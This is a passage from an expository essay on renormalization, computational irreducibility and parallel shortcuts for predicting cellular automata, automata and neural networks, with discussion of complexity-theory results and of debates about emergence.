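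The proof assumes short-range interactions and a very wide buffer. The numerical check agreed closely with the theory, but it used a cylinder only three spins around. Within these limits, relevance can be understood in terms of prediction, because the variables that survive coarse-graining are the ones that carry the most information about distant parts of the system.

### Where renormalization fails

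Renormalization simplifies a system only if the coarse interactions stay manageable, and keeping them manageable can be difficult even in the two-dimensional Ising model. Suppose we remove every second spin in a checkerboard pattern. Summing over each removed spin links its four neighbours to one another. At the critical coupling of 0.441, one round produces a nearest-neighbour coupling of 0.275, a diagonal coupling of 0.137 and a four-spin interaction of −0.036.

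In the next round, the spins we want to remove also interact with each other, so summing over them produces couplings at ever greater distances. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that an exact coarse description can be very hard to work with. We can drop the long-range couplings, but then the coarse model no longer reproduces the original exactly. Kadanoff's blocks also require approximations. Such approximations work when interactions are mostly local and the dropped terms have little effect on what we want to predict.

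Some parameters shrink under coarse-graining, but setting them to zero still changes the large-scale behaviour. Physicists call these parameters dangerously irrelevant. An analyst therefore has to check whether dropping a term changes the quantity of interest, as well as how small the term is.

Renormalization also needs a way to order variables from fine to coarse. In a magnet, distance provides one. *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group* (2021) notes that most schemes need this ordering in advance, whereas the information bottleneck needs someone to choose what the summary should predict.

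It may be impossible to work out where the flow ends, even if every round is easy to compute. Watson and colleagues proved this for a grid of quantum particles whose interactions encode a computer program. The system has an energy gap, meaning that exciting it takes at least some fixed amount of energy, exactly when the program eventually halts. Alan Turing showed that no general method can decide whether a program halts, so none can decide whether such a system has a gap.

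Each round replaces two-by-two blocks of particles with single ones. After k rounds, one of the parameters equals −2^k as long as the blocks are too small to contain a halting run of the program. If a block ever becomes large enough to contain such a run, a positive term appears and grows roughly fourfold per round. It soon outweighs the negative term, and the system flows to a different fixed point. Until the positive term appears, the parameter's value doesn't indicate whether this will happen.

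Some flows are chaotic, so a tiny error in the starting parameters grows exponentially. But if we know the parameters exactly, we can in principle follow the flow as far as we like. In the system that Watson and colleagues studied, we can also calculate any finite number of rounds, but knowing the starting parameters exactly isn't enough to determine how many rounds we need. They designed the system to encode a computer, so the proof doesn't show that ordinary materials behave this way. It does rule out a general procedure for finding every system's large-scale behaviour from its microscopic rules.

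### What could play the part of scale in a neural network?

If renormalization worked on neural networks, it could show which of their internal details affect behaviour and which an analyst can ignore. The research organization PIBBSS suggests, in *opportunity space renormalization for ai safety*, applying it to both the process that generates the training data and the network's internal activity. But the neurons in a layer have no positions, and we can reorder them without changing what the network computes. Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, write that researchers "lack a precise, let alone a canonical, notion" of scale in data or models.

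In place of scale, they use how easily a network learns a pattern. In the theory of very wide networks, the function to be learned can be broken into independent patterns, much as a sound can be broken into frequencies. With P training examples, the network learns a fraction λ/(λ + κ/P) of each pattern, where κ is the amount of noise in training and λ measures how strongly the untrained network is biased towards that pattern. Patterns with small λ are the fine detail. If the patterns are ranked from largest λ to smallest, and λ is inversely proportional to the square of the rank, four times as much data lets the network learn about twice as many patterns.

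Peraza Coppola and colleagues remove the patterns that the network can't learn, rescale the rest, and classify small departures from the wide-network theory as relevant or irrelevant. They find a form of universality, in which different networks approach the wide-network theory as the amount of data grows. The interactions connect all the patterns instead of only neighbouring ones, so the usual scaling exponents are not well defined, and they use "scaling intervals" instead. The results cover only networks that depart weakly from the wide-network theory, which leaves out much of what makes large networks hard to understand.

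Another candidate is depth, with each layer acting as one round of coarse-graining. Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026), in *Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure*, tested this with a six-block network trained to fill in missing symbols in sequences from Markov chains. They measured the effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions that the network's activity uses. The effective rank fell from 14.4 at the input to 1.7 at the last layer for a chain with short memory, but didn't fall for a chain with long memory. Nearly all the change occurred at one or two layers, which doesn't fit gradual coarse-graining.

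Haggi-Mani and Rish describe a network that processes each position separately, so it can't use the surrounding symbols. Its best prediction for a missing symbol always depends only on how often each symbol occurs overall, and longer memory in the data can't improve it. This makes it hard to accept their conclusion that the network keeps the information that matters for prediction and discards the rest. The 16 symbols were also more evenly distributed in one chain than in the other, which may explain the difference in rank.

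Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, defined a distance between neurons instead. They studied grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only later answers new ones correctly. They trained 30 networks, each with 500 hidden neurons, to add numbers modulo 97. They treated two neurons as strongly coupled if changing the strength of one altered how much the other's strength affected the training error. They then arranged the neurons in a line so that strongly coupled ones were close together, and merged adjacent pairs into 250 blocks.

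Chen and colleagues used the change in the average couplings to calculate five exponents for the networks' behaviour near the transition. These agreed with direct measurements to within 10 percent, which is encouraging, but the constructed line is only weakly local. The closest pairs of neurons are on average just 2.1 times as strongly coupled as the most distant ones. They also kept only two parameters, and both were relevant, so the analysis doesn't show that coarse-graining makes any detail of the network unimportant. Someone trying to simplify the network would need to know that.

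Greenspan and colleagues consider several other candidates for a scale. The clearest is the noise level in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. At high noise, only the overall composition is visible, and textures and edges appear as the noise falls. For language models, they suggest the length of the text considered, since topic and tone change slowly while grammar changes from word to word. Sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, give finer descriptions as that set grows, so a feature for "scientist" may split into separate ones for Einstein and Turing. But Greenspan and colleagues don't count the size of the set as a scale, because the scale involved is probably more complicated than any single setting.

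They expect that researchers will have to find the right scale by experiment, and think it may combine several of the candidates. They want a guarantee that, once we know the coarse features, changes in the remaining detail can alter a chosen behaviour by at most a stated amount. No one has such a guarantee for a large network. A feature that is active on one input in a million adds almost nothing to the average variation in a network's activity, so a method that ranks features by variation would discard it, even if it determines what the network does with that input.

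## Testing whether the future can be computed faster than by running the process

Coarse-graining makes a process easier to predict by leaving out detail. We need a shortcut to predict the detail itself, such as the value of one cell a thousand steps from now, without running every step. We can prove that a shortcut exists by producing one, but proving that none exists is much harder.

Rule 90 has a shortcut that covers many steps in one jump. Two steps replace each cell with the sum of the cells two places to its left and right, counting 1 + 1 as 0. Repeating this jump adds the cell's original value twice, which cancels, so four steps give the sum of the cells four places to the left and right. In general, 2^k steps give the sum of the two cells 2^k places away. Since 1,000 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, six jumps replace 1,000 steps.

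Finding one cell after 1,000 steps by simulation takes 500,500 cell updates. With the jumps, the cell is the sum of two cells, each of which is the sum of two others, and so on, back to 2⁶ = 64 cells of the starting row. That takes 63 additions, which processors working in parallel can finish in six rounds. A cell at a later step can even be easier to compute. After 1,023 steps, the sum contains 1,024 starting cells, but after 1,024 steps it contains only two.

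Rule 150, which adds up all three cells, has a similar shortcut. Wolfram's *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* gives a formula for the column next to the centre when the row starts with a single 1. Counting the starting row as the first, the nth value is 1 if n ends in an odd number of zeros in binary, and 0 otherwise. A million ends in six zeros in binary, so the millionth value is 0.

### Advancing a small machine in parallel

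We can forecast a small hidden Markov model far ahead by repeatedly squaring its transition table. Updating a predictor on a long record of observations needs a different shortcut, because each symbol has its own table. We can treat each symbol as a map from old states to new ones and combine the maps in pairs.

The predictor of the even process has two states, even and odd. The symbol 0 leads to even from either state, and 1 swaps the two states. Suppose the record is 01100111.

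1. In the first round, we combine the symbols into 01, 10, 01 and 11. The pair 01 leads to odd from either state, 10 leads to even from either state, and 11 leaves the state unchanged.
2. In the second round, we combine these pairs. The first four symbols always lead to even, and the last four always lead to odd.
3. In the third round, we combine the two halves. The whole record leads to odd, so the next symbol must be 1.

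Eight symbols take three rounds, and a million take 20. The method works because we can group the maps in any way as long as we keep their order. We can group the tables that update a belief state in the same way if we divide by the sum only at the end. An observer of the Mess3 process can therefore find the belief after a million symbols in 20 rounds of multiplying three-by-three tables, although the process has infinitely many causal states.

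Combining maps reduces the number of rounds but not the total work. A record of eight symbols still needs seven combinations, and each has to cover every state the machine might have been in. This takes little work for two states, but a machine with 20 bits of memory has about a million states, and one with 100 bits has more than any computer could list. The shortcut is practical only if the memory grows no faster than the logarithm of the length of the record. The row of a cellular automaton grows much faster than that, and each extra cell doubles the number of possible rows.

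### Splitting a machine into counters and resets

In the 1960s, Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved that we can build any finite automaton from two kinds of parts, resets and simple groups. A reset either keeps its state or jumps to a fixed one. A simple group is a set of reversible operations that we can't break down any further, such as the turns of a dial with a prime number of positions. The even process uses both kinds, because 1 turns a two-position dial and 0 resets it.

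Krohn and Rhodes connect the parts in a chain, and each part receives the input symbol and the states of the parts before it. For example, a four-position dial can be built from two two-position dials that work like the digits of a binary counter, so the second turns only when the first returns to 0. We can't update the second dial without knowing the state of the first, so the parts of such a chain are generally not modules.

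The decomposition shows which machines we can advance even faster. The position of a dial depends only on how many times it has turned, so a device that can count many symbols at once finds it in a single round. For a reset, we only need the most recent symbol that triggered it. In the even process, we find the last 0 and count the 1s after it, however long the record is. Other machines contain groups that don't break down into dials. The smallest such group is the 60 ways to rearrange five objects by an even number of swaps. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that tracking these rearrangements is as hard as evaluating any logical formula.

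Bingbin Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, applied this theory to transformers, whose layers can each combine information from many positions at once. They proved that about log T layers are enough to track any finite automaton over T symbols. If all the automaton's groups break down into dials, the number of layers needed doesn't depend on T and is at most on the order of n² log n, where n is the number of states. For all other automata, no fixed number of layers is enough unless a widely believed conjecture about circuits is false.

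They also trained small transformers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. The networks learned to track the states accurately with far fewer than 100 layers, but these shortcuts were brittle. One task was to say whether a string contained an odd or even number of 1s. A random string of 100 bits nearly always contains between 35 and 65 of them, and the networks did badly on strings with unusual numbers of 1s. A network that had learned to switch between two states at each 1 would not have had this problem. Training the networks to write out intermediate states made them more reliable on longer strings.

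Li, Guo and Andreas later trained language models to follow a series of rearrangements and examined how the models did it (*(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, 2025). Some models combined neighbouring groups of rearrangements, much as in the three rounds above. Others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible answers, and then combined groups in the same way. Models using the first method tended to generalize better.

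### Nonlinear rules built from linear ones

We can jump ahead in Rule 90 because the rule only adds. In the 1990s, Cristopher Moore showed that fast parallel methods also exist for some rules that multiply as well as add. These methods work because we can build the rules from layers, each of which is linear once we know the earlier layers.

Suppose each cell holds two bits, a and b. The a bits follow Rule 90. Each new b is the sum of the neighbouring b bits, plus the product of the neighbouring a bits. The product makes the rule nonlinear, so we can't add two solutions to get a third. But we can first compute the a bits at every step, using the jumps, and then treat their products as known inputs to the b bits. The b bits and these inputs are only ever added, so each product spreads exactly as a single 1 spreads under Rule 90. Each final b is therefore a sum of starting b bits and products,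 and we know in advance which ones to add.

After 1,000 steps, all but about 52,000 of the products in that sum cancel out, and we can add the remaining ones in pairs in 16 rounds. Including the jumps for the a layer, the prediction takes about 26 rounds instead of 1,000. The total work still grows as the square of the number of steps, because this method, like simulation, computes the a bits at every step.

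In Moore's more general construction, the first layer can also control how the second combines its neighbours. Predicting t steps then takes on the order of (log t)² rounds. Moore used the method to follow the defects in Rule 18, which wander through a regular pattern and annihilate in pairs. An observer could easily mistake these defects for random walkers with no shortcut.

### The evidence that Rule 110 has no shortcut

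Matthew Cook's proof that Rule 110 can imitate any computer uses a simple machine called a cyclic tag system. The machine has a word of 0s and 1s and a fixed list of strings, which it uses in rotation, one per step. At each step, it deletes the first symbol of the word and, if that symbol was a 1, adds the current string to the end. If the list is 10 and 1, the word 11 becomes 110, then 101, then 0110, and then 110 again, but now the other string is next. With suitable lists, such systems can carry out any computation.

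Cook built one out of gliders, small patterns that keep their shape as they move through the row. Stationary gliders in the middle represent the word. Gliders representing the list arrive from the right, and others arrive from the left and fix newly added symbols in place.

Universality alone doesn't show that Rule 110 is hard to speed up. In Cook's original chain of translations, simulating t steps of a computer could take a number of Rule 110 steps that grows exponentially with t. A shortcut that skipped most of those steps might only make up for the inefficient translation. In 2006, Neary and Woods found a translation in which the number of steps grows only polynomially, which proved that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete.

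P is the class of problems that can be solved in polynomial time, and NC is the class of those that also have a fast parallel method. If P and NC are different, no method with a polynomial number of processors can take every starting row of Rule 110 and predict the row t steps later in a number of rounds that stays below a fixed power of log t. This doesn't rule out a method that is this fast for some starting rows, or a smaller speedup for all of them.

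- A method could take √t rounds. For a million steps, that is 1,000 rounds, while (log₂ t)³ is about 8,000, so at this size the permitted method would be faster than some of the excluded ones.
- Particular starting rows, such as a single 1, could have shortcuts.
- A method could need less total work than simulation, because P-completeness concerns only the number of successive rounds.

A lookup table can modestly speed up any elementary rule. We divide the row into blocks of eight cells and, for each possible set of three neighbouring blocks, store the contents of the middle block eight steps later. The table has about 17 million entries, and each lookup replaces 64 cell updates. But the number of steps that each round of lookups covers grows only as the logarithm of the table's size, so the method does not take far fewer steps than running the rule directly.

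The table compares methods for finding a single value after t steps or t symbols, leaving out constant factors.

| Process and method | Total work | Successive rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 90, simulation | t² | t |
| Rule 90, jumps | at most t | log t |
| Two-state predictor, one symbol at a time | t | t |
| Two-state predictor, combining maps | t | log t |
| Two-layer automaton above, parallel method | t² | log t |
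| Rule 110, simulation with lookup tables | t²/(log t)² | t/log t |

Memory is a third resource, and we can often save it by recomputing results instead of storing them. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists a result on simulating a one-tape machine in memory that grows as the two-fifths power of its running time. Ignoring constants, a run of a million steps would need about 250 units of memory, but this saving doesn't give us the answer any sooner.

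### A formal definition of irreducibility

Wolfram's informal idea of computational irreducibility is that the only way to find the nth state is to go through all the earlier ones. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, point out that this is too strict if taken literally. A program could compute a slightly altered version of every state and undo the alteration at the end. It would never visit the original states, but it wouldn't be a shortcut. They also reject a definition based on speed alone, because a program might take a completely different route that is just as long.

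Their definition has three parts.

1. A simulator is a program that writes out the first n states in order. Let T(n) be the time that the fastest simulator takes.
2. An approximate simulator writes out a series of intermediate results in order. A fixed second program can recover each state from the corresponding result in much less than T(n)/n steps, the average time per state.
3. A process is irreducible if every program that computes the nth state for all n is an approximate simulator.

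The same program has to work for every n, because for any single n there is a fast program that prints the stored answer. For this reason, Zwirn and Delahaye also decided against measuring the complexity of individual states. A single-bit state can't be complex, however long it takes to compute.

They then prove that no program can compute an irreducible process faster than the fastest simulator, apart from a constant factor. Any program that computes the nth state is by definition an approximate simulator, so we can pause it at each intermediate result, recover the true state and write it down. The n recoveries together take much less time than T(n). The modified program is a true simulator, so it must take at least about T(n), and the original program takes almost as long.

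The proof is short because most of the required assumptions are already in the definition. Applying the theorem to a process requires showing that every possible program for it is an approximate simulator, which Zwirn and Delahaye leave as an open problem. Their candidates for computational irreducibility include the powers of 2 written in decimal, factorials, the nth prime number, Rule 30 and Rule 110.

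Powers of 2, factorials and prime numbers can all be computed faster than by working through the sequence one term at a time. We can compute 2 to the power of a million with about 20 squarings and a few extra doublings, which is far faster than computing a million successive powers. We can compute n! by multiplying its factors in pairs, then multiplying the results in pairs, and so on, which is much faster than computing every smaller factorial. We can also count the primes below a number without listing them, which gives a fast way to find the nth prime.

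Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, accepts that a program for powers or factorials need not compute all the smaller ones. He suggests a harder function, which takes the kth bit of 3^k for every k up to n, adds these bits, and keeps the first bit of the total. But the bits can be added in any order, so a program could start from 3^n, repeatedly divide by 3, and apparently reach the answer without producing the function's values for smaller n. Many processors could also compute all the bits at once and add them in pairs. This function therefore has a fast parallel method, even if no sequential program can save much time.

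Computer scientists have proved one general limit on total work without relying on unproved assumptions. A universal machine can run any program from its description. Zwirn and Delahaye explain why we can't speed up such a machine by much more than a factor of (log n)². If we could, every program would run faster by about that factor. But the time hierarchy theorem shows that some functions can be computed in about n² (log n)² steps and not in n². So no method can predict all programs much faster than running them, though a method might still do so for a particular program.

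### Rule 30 and its three prize questions

Rule 30 is the best-known candidate for irreducibility among simple processes. It sets each new cell to p + q + r + qr, where p, q and r are the left, middle and right cells and we again count 1 + 1 as 0. Without the product qr, this would be Rule 150, which has a shortcut.

Wolfram's three prize questions concern the middle column of Rule 30 when the starting row has a single 1. The first is whether the column ever begins to repeat. It doesn't in the first billion steps, but it could start later. Erica Jen proved that two adjacent columns can't both become periodic. Her proof uses the fact that Rule 30 can be run sideways, because a cell's current and next values, together with its right neighbour's current value, determine its left neighbour's current value.

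If two adjacent columns both repeated from some step onwards, the column to their left, which they determine, would repeat from the same step with the same period, and so would every column further left. A column far enough to the left stays at 0 until the repetition has started and completed a full period, so it would have to stay at 0 forever. But the pattern's left edge moves one cell per step and eventually puts a 1 in every column it reaches, so two adjacent columns cannot both repeat. No one has extended this argument to a single column.

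The second question is whether 0 and 1 occur equally often in the long run. Wolfram reports 500,025,038 ones and 499,974,962 zeros in the first billion values. The difference of about 50,000 is unsurprising, since a billion tosses of a fair coin would typically produce a difference of about 32,000. Every possible string of up to 22 symbols also appears in the column. These checks make an obvious bias unlikely, but they can't prove that the long-run frequencies are equal.

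The third question is whether finding the nth value takes at least on the order of n operations. Plain simulation takes about n², so a method could be much faster than simulation and still not beat that threshold. Wolfram acknowledges that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. He expects regularities in the pattern to allow some saving below n², but his attempts to predict the column with neural networks failed.

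The third question concerns only one starting row, so it would remain open even if someone proved that Rule 30 is universal, as Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence suggests, or that predicting it is P-complete.

Some parts of the Rule 30 pattern are easy to predict. *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30* (2023) studies the run of 1s at one edge. Its length in successive rows is 1, 3, 1, 4, 1, 3, 1, 6 and so on, a nested sequence that never becomes periodic. The diagonals that run alongside the right edge are all periodic, and their cycle lengths are powers of two, so we can find a distant cell on any of them from one recorded cycle. According to an amateur project page, *Rule 30: One Black Cell* (2026), the 54th diagonal repeats every 4,194,304 rows. These cycles don't help us predict the middle column, because it lies on the tth diagonal at step t and keeps reaching diagonals with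 longer periods. The same page listed all three prize questions as open in October 2026, seven years after Wolfram announced them.

### Unproved assumptions after 2026

The case against a fast parallel method for Rule 110 assumes that P and NC are different. In autumn 2026, AI systems settled many long-standing questions in complexity theory, so we can now compare some of the field's expectations with the answers.

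One assumption that failed is the exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to n variables so that every condition in a list is satisfied, where each condition involves three variables. The hypothesis is that, for some fixed c above zero, every method takes at least 2^(cn) steps. In October 2026, OpenAI published a method that takes a number of steps whose exponent grows as n log log n/√(log n), which is eventually smaller than cn for any such c. Lance Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), he had warned that a stronger version of the hypothesis was uncertain, but thought that no one was likely to disprove it soon.

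The new method saves very little at realistic sizes. Even if the constant left out of the exponent were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, a million variables would give an exponent of about 970,000. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the method will ever beat the standard practical approach. Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. Those problems may still be hard, but researchers now need a different argument to show it.

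The Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies, is a more worrying precedent for claims of irreducibility. From the 1960s, the standard method took on the order of N log N operations for N measurements. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, describes OpenAI's proof that about N√(log N) linear operations are enough, with a matching proof that no method of this kind can do better. For a million measurements, leaving out constants, this reduces the work from 20 operations per measurement to about 4.5. People had used and studied this calculation for sixty years without finding the saving. Far fewer have looked for a shortcut for Rule 30, so their failure to find one is weaker evidence that none exists.

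Both surprises concerned exact rates of growth. Zwirn and Delahaye's kind of irreducibility also requires an exact rate, since it allows no saving beyond a constant factor. The assumption that P and NC differ is much less strict. A method for Rule 110 that took √t rounds, or even the hundredth root of t, would not refute it. The assumption is therefore safer than a claim that nothing beats simulation, although the events of 2026 are a reason for less confidence in both.

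Other results matched what most researchers expected. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports a proof of the unique games conjecture. Many arguments that approximate solutions are hard to find had assumed this conjecture. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP and VNP, two classes of polynomials, are different. This means that no circuit with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a sum of products of the entries in a square table. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) gives the lower bounds from the two proofs, which are larger than any polynomial but smaller than exponential.

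The separation of VP from VNP does not help separate P from NC. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that every circuit in VP can be rebuilt to need only on the order of (log n)² successive rounds. Every polynomial in VP therefore has a fast parallel method. These methods don't carry over to Rule 110 because VP contains only polynomials whose degree stays moderate. Rule 90's formula has degree one no matter how many times we apply the rule. Rule 110's formula is q + r + qr + pqr, and substituting it into itself can triple the degree at every step.

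The P versus NP question, whether we can efficiently solve every problem whose solutions we can efficiently check, was still open on 3 December 2026. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow writes that no one has a good approach and that he doesn't expect a proof in his lifetime. Aaronson feels a proof is not far away. He lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent after the exponential time hypothesis was disproved, then raised it to 96 percent after VP and VNP were separated.

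Whether P equals NC also appears to be an open question. Fortnow's catalogue of the October results contains 40 groups in theoretical computer science, and none of them settles it. A proof that P and NP differ wouldn't settle it either, because no one knows how to derive an answer to one question from an answer to the other. If P equals NC, Rule 110 could be computed in few parallel rounds, but this might require t¹⁰⁰ processors.

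## What a finding of irreducibility rules out and what it leaves open

Complexity theorists have to analyse rules one at a time to show that each probably has no fast parallel method. Wolfram's much broader argument would cover most complicated processes, including those nobody has analysed.

### Wolfram's general argument

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram proposed the Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost all processes that aren't obviously simple can perform equally sophisticated computations. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) interprets the principle's central claim as saying that any process, in nature or in a computer, is a universal computer unless it settles into a constant or repeating pattern.

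A predictor is also a process, so it can't be more powerful than a universal computer. A universal computer can simulate any machine, including one built to be faster than it. If the simulation takes little extra time, a predictor that was always faster than the universal computer would have to be faster than itself. The time hierarchy theorem makes this idea precise, but it rules out only a single method that greatly speeds up every program.

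On this view, scientists succeed mainly where they find exceptions to irreducibility, which Wolfram calls pockets of reducibility. For example, a formula gives the position of an ideal pendulum at any time, but no one has such a formula for the ball in a pinball machine.

A process that seems unpredictable can also contain a predictable stretch. *Explaining Emergence* (Zwirn, 2023) describes Langton's ant, which walks over a grid, turns one way on white squares and the other way on black ones, and changes the colour of each square as it leaves. On an empty grid, it wanders apparently at random for about 10,000 steps, then repeats a pattern of 104 steps forever and moves off in a straight line. From then on, we can work out its position after a billion steps from a single cycle, but no one knows how to predict that the repeating pattern will appear without simulating the first 10,000 steps.

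The principle is the least secure part of the argument. Tabatabaei Ghomi lists Rule 90 among the random-looking rules that Wolfram considers irreducible, yet Rule 90 has a shortcut. Rule 90 draws a regular nested pattern when the row starts with a single 1, so Wolfram could answer that it is obviously simple. But when the row starts at random, its pattern looks about as disordered as Rule 30's. Looking complicated is therefore weak evidence that a rule is universal, and mathematicians have proved universality for very few cellular automata.

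### Starting conditions, approximations and averages

A proof of universality concerns only carefully chosen starting conditions. If building a computer inside Rule 110 takes a particular arrangement of 1,000 cells, the chance that a random row contains it at a given place is about 1 in 10³⁰¹. Random rows may be hard to predict for some other reason, but universality doesn't show that they are. The halting problem is similar in that no single program can tell whether every other program will halt, but different programs can do so for large classes of cases.

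Problems that are hard in the worst case can be manageable in practice. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every town on a list and returns to the start. Tabatabaei Ghomi cites an estimate that a being with every atom in the universe as a processor would need 10⁶² centuries to solve it for 100 towns. Such estimates assume that the program tries every route. In 2006, the program Concorde found the exact shortest route for a chip-design problem with 85,900 points. If an approximate answer is enough, a simple method quickly finds a route at most twice as long as the shortest.

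Allowing some error makes some problems easier, but for others an approximate answer is as hard to find as an exact one. A claim that a process can't be forecast even approximately therefore needs its own proof.

Averages are often easy to predict even when the details aren't. In Rule 30's middle column, about half of the next billion values will almost certainly be 1s, although no one has a quick way to find a particular value. The Lorenz system is a similar case. It consists of three equations for a chaotic flow, and its solutions trace the shape of a butterfly. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trained a language model to predict the system's state after 30 Lyapunov times, each of which destroys about 1.44 bits of information about the starting point. The model was given the starting point to only 10 bits per coordinate, and it predicted the state almost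 no better than a model given no starting point. But it did learn roughly how often the system visits each part of the butterfly. More computing time would not have improved its predictions of the state, because they were limited by the missing digits of the starting point.

### Does irreducibility imply unpredictability?

Some philosophers, including Mark Bedau and Philippe Huneman, use irreducibility to define emergence. They call a large-scale phenomenon emergent if no one can derive it from the behaviour of the parts except by simulation. They argue that such a phenomenon would be unpredictable for any observer, however clever.

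Tabatabaei Ghomi disagrees. He considers several possible meanings of irreducibility and concludes that each rules out prediction only for all cases at once, over unlimited times, or with perfect precision. For example, definitions based on how computing time grows don't rule out quick predictions of short runs. In his comparison of ways to count dividing bacteria, until about the tenth generation, a method whose running time grows exponentially is faster than one whose running time grows in proportion to the number of generations.

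He points out that forecasters grade predictions on a scale and don't demand perfection. One common scale is the Brier score, which adds the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened for each possible outcome, then averages the totals over all the forecasts. Lower scores are better. Suppose two forecasters predict whether it will rain on each of ten days, and both are right on the same six. If one is always 60 percent confident and the other 90 percent, they score 0.48 and 0.66 respectively. Someone who said 50 percent every day would score 0.50.

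This creates a dilemma for Bedau and Huneman. If they call a phenomenon emergent whenever perfect prediction is impossible, everything in nature is emergent. If they accept less than perfect prediction, irreducibility no longer guarantees that prediction will fail. Tabatabaei Ghomi adds that coarse-graining can remove irreducibility, but his example, coarse-graining Rule 110 to Rule 0, is weak because it leaves almost nothing to predict.

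Irreducibility concerns how much computation a prediction takes, not whether prediction is possible. Zwirn separates this amount, which he considers objective, from surprise, which depends on the observer. A being that could simulate thousands of steps in its head might not be surprised by Langton's ant, but longer processes would still surprise it. Bounds on how the computation grows with the length of a run also matter for finite runs. For example, if every method needs at least a tenth as many steps as simulation for runs of more than a million steps, a billion-step forecast takes at least 100 million steps.

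This reply defends irreducibility as a property of a task, but it doesn't show that irreducibility implies unpredictability. No example has yet been proven to satisfy Zwirn's definition.

Pseudorandomness is a stronger property that does make prediction fail by ordinary standards. A random-number generator is pseudorandom if no practical test can distinguish its output from coin tosses, and cryptographers try to build generators with this property. If they succeed, no practical forecaster who sees only the output can score noticeably better than 0.50. Tabatabaei Ghomi's objection therefore works against irreducibility but not against every computational explanation of unpredictability.

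### Trying to outrun small machines

If irreducibility is common, a program that searches for formulas should often fail to predict a simple machine's output faster than the machine computes it. In *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011) tested this on Turing machines, simple computers that read and write symbols on a tape. They ran all 2,985,984 machines with three states and two symbols on 21 inputs, for up to 1,000 steps each. When a machine hadn't finished on some inputs, their program looked for a formula that fitted the results so far and used it to predict the missing outputs, running times and memory use. They then ran the machines for longer to check the predictions.

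After some improvements, the program failed on only 8 of 1,684 cases. These eight machines ran the longest, one of them for 894,481,409 steps, and their outputs grew extremely fast. Even they were partly predictable. The outputs of one begin 21, 43, 1367, 2735, 1398111, 2796223, and every second number is one more than twice the number before it.

A failed prediction is poor evidence that no shortcut exists. The program failed on 69 of 30,955 four-state machines. For one of these, it predicted a running time of 45,925 steps, but the machine took 43,739. The correct number is three times the value two places earlier in the sequence, plus 2, and nearly all the values in that half of the sequence follow the same rule. A slightly better program would have found this rule.

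The low failure rates are also weak evidence against Wolfram. Zenil and colleagues kept only those four-state machines whose first results matched a function that smaller machines compute. This selection favours simple behaviour. Wolfram's principle exempts obviously simple processes, which probably include most machines of this size.

### Which physical models have fast parallel simulations?

Physicists have asked the same question about models of growth and magnetism. In *Complexity, parallel computation and statistical physics*, Jonathan Machta defines a system's depth as the smallest number of parallel steps that can generate a typical state of it. He assumes an idealized computer whose processors all access a shared memory instantly, so depth excludes the time signals take to travel. A spiral galaxy takes hundreds of millions of years to form and a hurricane takes days, but Machta considers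 them about equally complex, since the galaxy takes longer mainly because it is larger. A gas in equilibrium has little depth, however many molecules it contains and however long it has existed.

Two models that both produce fractals can have very different depths. In diffusion-limited aggregation, particles wander in at random, one at a time, and stick to a cluster when they touch it. The cluster grows branches that block the paths of later particles. In *The Computational Complexity of Generating Random Fractals*, Machta and Greenlaw found that this process is highly sequential and that working out the cluster from the particles' paths is P-complete. In Mandelbrot percolation, we divide a square into smaller squares, delete some at random, and repeat within each remaining square. The random choices are independent, so a parallel computer can make them all at once and finish in a fixed number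 of rounds.

A small change to the rules can also affect how fast a process can be simulated. In internal diffusion-limited aggregation, particles start at the centre of the cluster and settle at the first empty site they reach. Machta reports a fast parallel simulation for this version. The clusters are nearly round, so a program can guess the shape and then correct the errors.

*Parallel Algorithm and Dynamic Exponent for Diffusion-limited Aggregation* explains that P-completeness results for random models treat the random numbers as part of the input. They therefore show only that it is hard to find the outcome of particular random choices under a particular method. Someone who needs only a typical outcome may be able to use another method. Machta and Greenlaw found that several standard algorithms for the Ising model are highly sequential, but a one-dimensional Ising chain is easy to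 generate directly. Whether two neighbours agree is independent of the other pairs, so we can choose whether each pair agrees all at once, then combine the results in pairs to find every spin.

A majority-vote cellular automaton is deterministic once its starting state is set. Each cell takes the value that most cells in its neighbourhood have, much as spins line up in a very cold magnet. These votes can act as logic gates. If one of three voters is always 0, the majority is the AND of the other two, and if one is always 1, it is the OR. In *Majority-Vote Cellular Automata, Ising Dynamics, and P-Completeness* (1997), Moore used such votes to build circuits in three or more dimensions and proved that predicting these automata is P-complete.

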